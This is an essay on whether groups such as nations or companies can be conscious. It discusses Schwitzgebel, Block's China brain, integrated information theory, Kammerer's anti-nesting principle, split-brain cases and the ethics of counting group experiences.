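He puts more weight on what the country does with the information. It responds to attacks, watches for asteroids, counts its own people in a census and announces its position on foreign affairs. He thinks it does these things at least as intelligently as a small mammal looks after itself.

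A materialist can avoid concluding that the United States is conscious by adding a requirement that it doesn't meet. The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness depends on very fast, closely timed activity across the brain. But a planet-sized alien whose thoughts took hours to cross its body wouldn't meet this requirement either, even if it talked to us about its feelings. Requiring language excludes rabbits and human babies, and it might not exclude the United States, which issues threats and signs treaties. If we require neurons, we have to explain what neurons have that nothing else could have.

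Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given grounds for believing that the country is conscious, challenged materialists to find a better criterion, or given a reason to distrust grand theories of mind. Reading the argument as a challenge to materialists seems safest, because it depends on features that brains and countries share at a very general level, and nobody knows whether those features make a brain conscious.

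### The nation-sized brain

Ned Block had used a similar case in 1978 for the opposite purpose. He was arguing against *functionalism*, the view that a mental state such as pain is whatever state plays the right role in relation to inputs, outputs and other mental states. In *The China Brain*, an excerpt from that work, he imagines an artificial body whose brain is the population of China. Satellites display a letter in the sky for everyone to see. Each of a billion people has a two-way radio and one simple instruction, such as "if the sky shows G and your light comes on, press your button and change the G to M". With the right instructions, the body could behave as you would for an hour.

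Functionalism implies that this system feels pain when someone treads on its foot. Block finds that absurd, and he thinks the absurdity counts against the theory unless someone can explain it away. One objection is that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look capable of feeling either. Block answers that we know from our own case that brains have feelings. He adds that the system's designers built it to copy us, so we can explain its screams without supposing that it feels pain.

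Paul and Patricia Churchland replied that a billion people would be far too few. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) gives their figure as at least 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The number easily gets that large if every possible input needs its own instruction, because 10⁸ light-sensitive cells that are each on or off can form about 10³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our sense that it feels nothing may be weak evidence.

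Block's point about copying doesn't apply to the United States, since nobody designed it to imitate a person. The remaining objection is the intuition that a country isn't conscious, and that intuition varies. List cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, whose participants readily attributed intentions to groups but seldom feelings, and another by Bryce Huebner and colleagues, which suggests that this reluctance is partly cultural. Intuition can also support group consciousness, since most people who hear about the antheads, furry animals whose brains have as many members as a nation, are probably willing to grant them feelings.

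### If only one level can be conscious

A materialist who accepts that groups have the right features for consciousness can still deny that they are conscious, by holding that a conscious mind can't have conscious minds as parts. *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (Schwitzgebel 2015) presents this as the natural second choice for anyone who has failed to find a feature that people have and groups lack.

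In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam, one of the founders of functionalism, stipulated that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that are separately capable of feeling pain. His only argument was that this rule avoids treating a swarm of bees as a single thing in pain. Block gave a counterexample. Suppose you breathe in some tiny conscious creatures, and each takes over the work of one of your neurons. You would talk and act exactly as before and say that you felt fine, but Putnam's rule implies that you would have stopped feeling anything.

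The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi reaches a similar principle from a theory with some mathematics in it. According to his *integrated information theory*, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts depend on one another, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). List explains a simplified version. Divide the system into two groups of parts, *A* and *B*. Keep the present state of *A* fixed, set *B* at random, and measure how uncertain *A*'s next state becomes. The result, EI(*B*→*A*), shows how much *A* depends on *B*. Then do the same in the other direction and add the two:

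EI(*B*→*A*) + EI(*A*→*B*)

Φ is this sum for the division at which the two groups depend on each other least, after an adjustment for their sizes.

If two switches copy each other at every step, setting one at random makes the other's next state uncertain by 1 bit. The same holds in reverse, so Φ is 2 bits. If four switches form two such pairs with no link between them, we can divide the four into those pairs. Neither pair depends on the other, so Φ for the four together is zero.

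Tononi adds an *exclusion postulate*, which says that when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. This lets a person be conscious while her neurons and her country aren't. Tononi defends the postulate with Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more things than we need. Schwitzgebel replies that we don't stop believing in hydrogen atoms because we already believe in protons and electrons. He also wonders why Tononi resists the idea that groups have low-grade consciousness, when Tononi's theory implies that a single light sensor has a little.

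Imagine an election with so many ballot questions, and such close links between voters, that the electorate's Φ approaches that of a human brain. Suppose each voter's brain scores 100 and the electorate scores 99.9, and then one more postal ballot raises the electorate to 100.1. Under the postulate, every voter loses consciousness, although nothing has changed inside their heads. They behave as before and still say they are tired, but they feel nothing. A defender can reply that no real election comes close to this, which is probably true. But the postulate still has the strange consequence that whether you are in pain can depend on how strangers communicate, even when their messages don't affect your brain.

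### Low integration in real groups

List thinks the theory counts against group consciousness even without the exclusion postulate, because the Φ of real groups must be low. Large organisations consist of departments that mostly run themselves, so we can separate the departments without breaking many connections. If we replaced part of a board of directors with a random process, the other directors would notice and carry on sensibly. And most of a group's thinking happens inside its members' heads, while much less depends on the links between them. He concludes that the Φ of a company or country wouldn't approach that of a mouse's brain, and that there is little or nothing it is like to be a group agent.

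He and Schwitzgebel differ because Schwitzgebel counts the total information flowing between people, while Φ depends on the place where the least flows. People in a country could exchange an enormous amount of information, but Φ would still be low if little of it passed between the eastern and western halves.

Some evidence supports the theory behind List's argument. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute little to consciousness, and its wiring seems less integrated. A magnetic pulse sent into the cortex produces a widespread, complicated response in someone who is awake, but a local or uniform one in someone who is in deep sleep or under anaesthetic. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that would do routine arithmetic and have an extremely high Φ. List answers that if high Φ is necessary for consciousness, groups aren't conscious,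 even if high Φ isn't sufficient.

Nobody has calculated Φ for a company, and List's three reasons are estimates. They are good reasons to expect a low Φ for the bread company, but they wouldn't rule out a higher Φ in a more tightly connected future group, and List allows for that.

### Members who think about the group

François Kammerer wanted a principle that rules out consciousness in the United States but not in the antheads or the traveller who breathed in tiny creatures. In *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015), he proposes that a group isn't conscious if the only reason it behaves as though it were conscious is that its members have conscious thoughts about the group.

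His principle says that a whole is not conscious if its members' roles require conscious thoughts about it and it would lose the relevant complexity without those roles. The insects in an anthead have no idea of the mammoth they belong to, and neurons could do their work, so the anthead can be conscious. Americans vote, enlist and pay taxes with the United States in mind, and the country would collapse if they had never heard of it, so it is not conscious under this principle. The principle also rules out a conscious bread company, because its manager raises prices for the company's sake. The woman who works there can still be conscious, since her white blood cells don't think about her.

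Kammerer bases this on a rule of economy, that we shouldn't call something conscious if the conscious states of other beings already explain what it does. We don't credit a puppet with feelings, because the puppeteer's mind explains its movements. If very clever creatures in your brain made you recite a theorem that no human could understand, he would say they, not you, were thinking about the theorem.

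In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has met, then raises three problems. It still allows other groups to be conscious as long as their members don't think about them, so it probably wouldn't rule out a conscious ant colony. Schwitzgebel cared more about whether any real group is conscious than about the United States.

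His second problem concerns a man called Leo, who belongs to a conscious group and manages its video of one part of the sea floor. On Monday he doesn't know the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out, and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but he keeps going because he doesn't want the group to lose its sight. He now needs to think about the group to do his job, so the group stops seeing that part of the sea floor. On Thursday he cheers up and the group sees it again. The video and everything the group did with it stayed the same all week.

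Kammerer could say that Leo's thought was never strictly required, since Leo managed without it on Monday. But by that standard, it is hard to show that any citizen's thoughts about the United States are required, because something unconscious might in principle do the same job.

The third problem is with the rule of economy itself. Cells can in principle explain what a person does, yet we don't conclude that she feels nothing. Schwitzgebel adds that group explanations can be simpler, much as List and Pettit argue about companies. But List accepts that groups are useful in explanations and still denies that they feel. Kammerer's puppet example still has some force, because we do lose a reason to believe in a creature's feelings when we find someone inside working the controls.

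### How could experiences combine?

William James gave the classic reason for doubting that minds can combine into a larger mind. If twelve men are each told one word of a twelve-word sentence, he argued, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, however hard the men think and however close together they stand. Philosophers who believe that tiny physical things have some form of consciousness face the same difficulty, which they call the combination problem. They have to explain how many small experiences make up one large one.

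Luke Roelofs answers James in *Combining Minds* (2019) by arguing that a whole can have an experience because one of its parts has it, much as a house is on fire when its kitchen is. The part and the whole then share a single experience, so there is no extra feeling to account for. Whether the whole has a unified view of anything depends on how its parts' experiences relate to one another. James's twelve men are a poor test because nothing connects their thoughts. If each man's word affected how the others understood theirs, as words do in one person's head, the case against a shared consciousness would be much weaker.

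The view that a whole has every experience its parts have makes nested minds coherent, which is enough to answer anyone who thinks they are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that they exist. It also makes group consciousness easy to achieve, since a crowd leaving a stadium would have a headache whenever one of its members did. The more interesting question is when the experiences in different people are connected closely enough to form one point of view, and conversation may connect them far too weakly.

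### Split brains and joined twins

Split-brain patients are one real case that bears on this question. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Starting in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others tested these patients by flashing a word to the left of where the patients were looking, so that it reached only the right half of the brain. The left half controls speech in most people, and the patients typically said they had seen nothing. But their left hand, which the right half controls, could pick out the object the word named.

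The operation may leave two conscious minds in one skull, but in everyday life the patients act and speak as one person. Nagel concluded in 1971 that no whole number of minds fits the facts. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients. Both could report that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But they couldn't compare a picture on one side of their field of view with a picture on the other. Pinto and his colleagues took this to mean that perception divides while consciousness stays whole. Critics can reply that the halves of the brain are still connected deeper down, and that one half can pick up cues from what the other makes the body do.

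If there are two minds after the operation, the cut may have created them, or it may have separated two minds that were already parts of a larger one. Behaviour before the operation looks the same either way. According to the exclusion postulate, the whole brain was conscious first and the halves became conscious only later. But the postulate also implies that, of the roughly 200 million fibres the surgeon cuts, a single one shifts consciousness from the whole brain to the halves.

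Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which pass signals from the senses to the rest of the brain. Susan Dominus described their family's observations in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011). Each girl seemed to know what the other was seeing or touching. Tatiana disliked ketchup and would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

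If the girls shared a single experience of ketchup, then experiences are less private than most philosophers have assumed, and Roelofs's idea that a part and a whole can share an experience is easier to accept. But the bridge might carry only signals, which each brain turns into its own experience, as two televisions can show pictures from one camera. The girls' different reactions fit this second explanation, though two people could also share a taste and differ in whether they like it. Researchers have published very few controlled tests of the twins. Neither girl is a part of the other, so even a shared experience would be an example of overlapping minds rather than of one mind inside another.

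### Whose interests count?

List holds that only beings capable of experience matter for their own sake. He concludes from his argument that a company can have rights, such as the right to make contracts, only so far as they serve individual people. He uses this to criticise the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling, which gave companies some of the same free-speech rights as citizens. Schwitzgebel can't rule out that an oil company is conscious, and says he worries about where this leads. Kammerer disputes List's moral premise. He argued in *Ethics Without Sentience* (2022) that consciousness probably doesn't have the special moral importance people give it, because our inner sense of what experiences are like is misleading. He has since defended this argument.

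Suppose that List is right about what matters but wrong about groups, and that the bread company can suffer. If it goes bankrupt and all hundred of its employees are miserable, should we count the misery of a hundred subjects or a hundred and one? On Roelofs's picture, the company may be miserable only because its staff are, in which case adding its misery to theirs counts the same feelings twice. This double counting would give extra weight to people who belong to more groups. The woman belongs to a company, a choir and a country, so her unhappiness would count four times, compared with once for someone who belongs to no groups.

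A headache raises the same problem within one person. If her brain has the headache, then perhaps so does her brain minus any one cell, which gives billions of overlapping subjects. That would not be a reason for a doctor to treat her before a patient in worse pain. The sensible approach is to count each experience once, however many subjects share it. An exclusion postulate also avoids the problem, by allowing only one subject, but it faces the difficulty raised by the postal ballot.

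Counting experiences doesn't help if the whole has experiences that its parts lack. A conscious company might dread a merger that every employee would welcome. That dread would be an additional harm and would have to count for something against the employees' relief. It is very hard to say how much, because nobody knows how to compare a company's feelings with a person's. Harsanyi's formula could include the company as one more member of the sum, but it doesn't specify how much weight each member should get.
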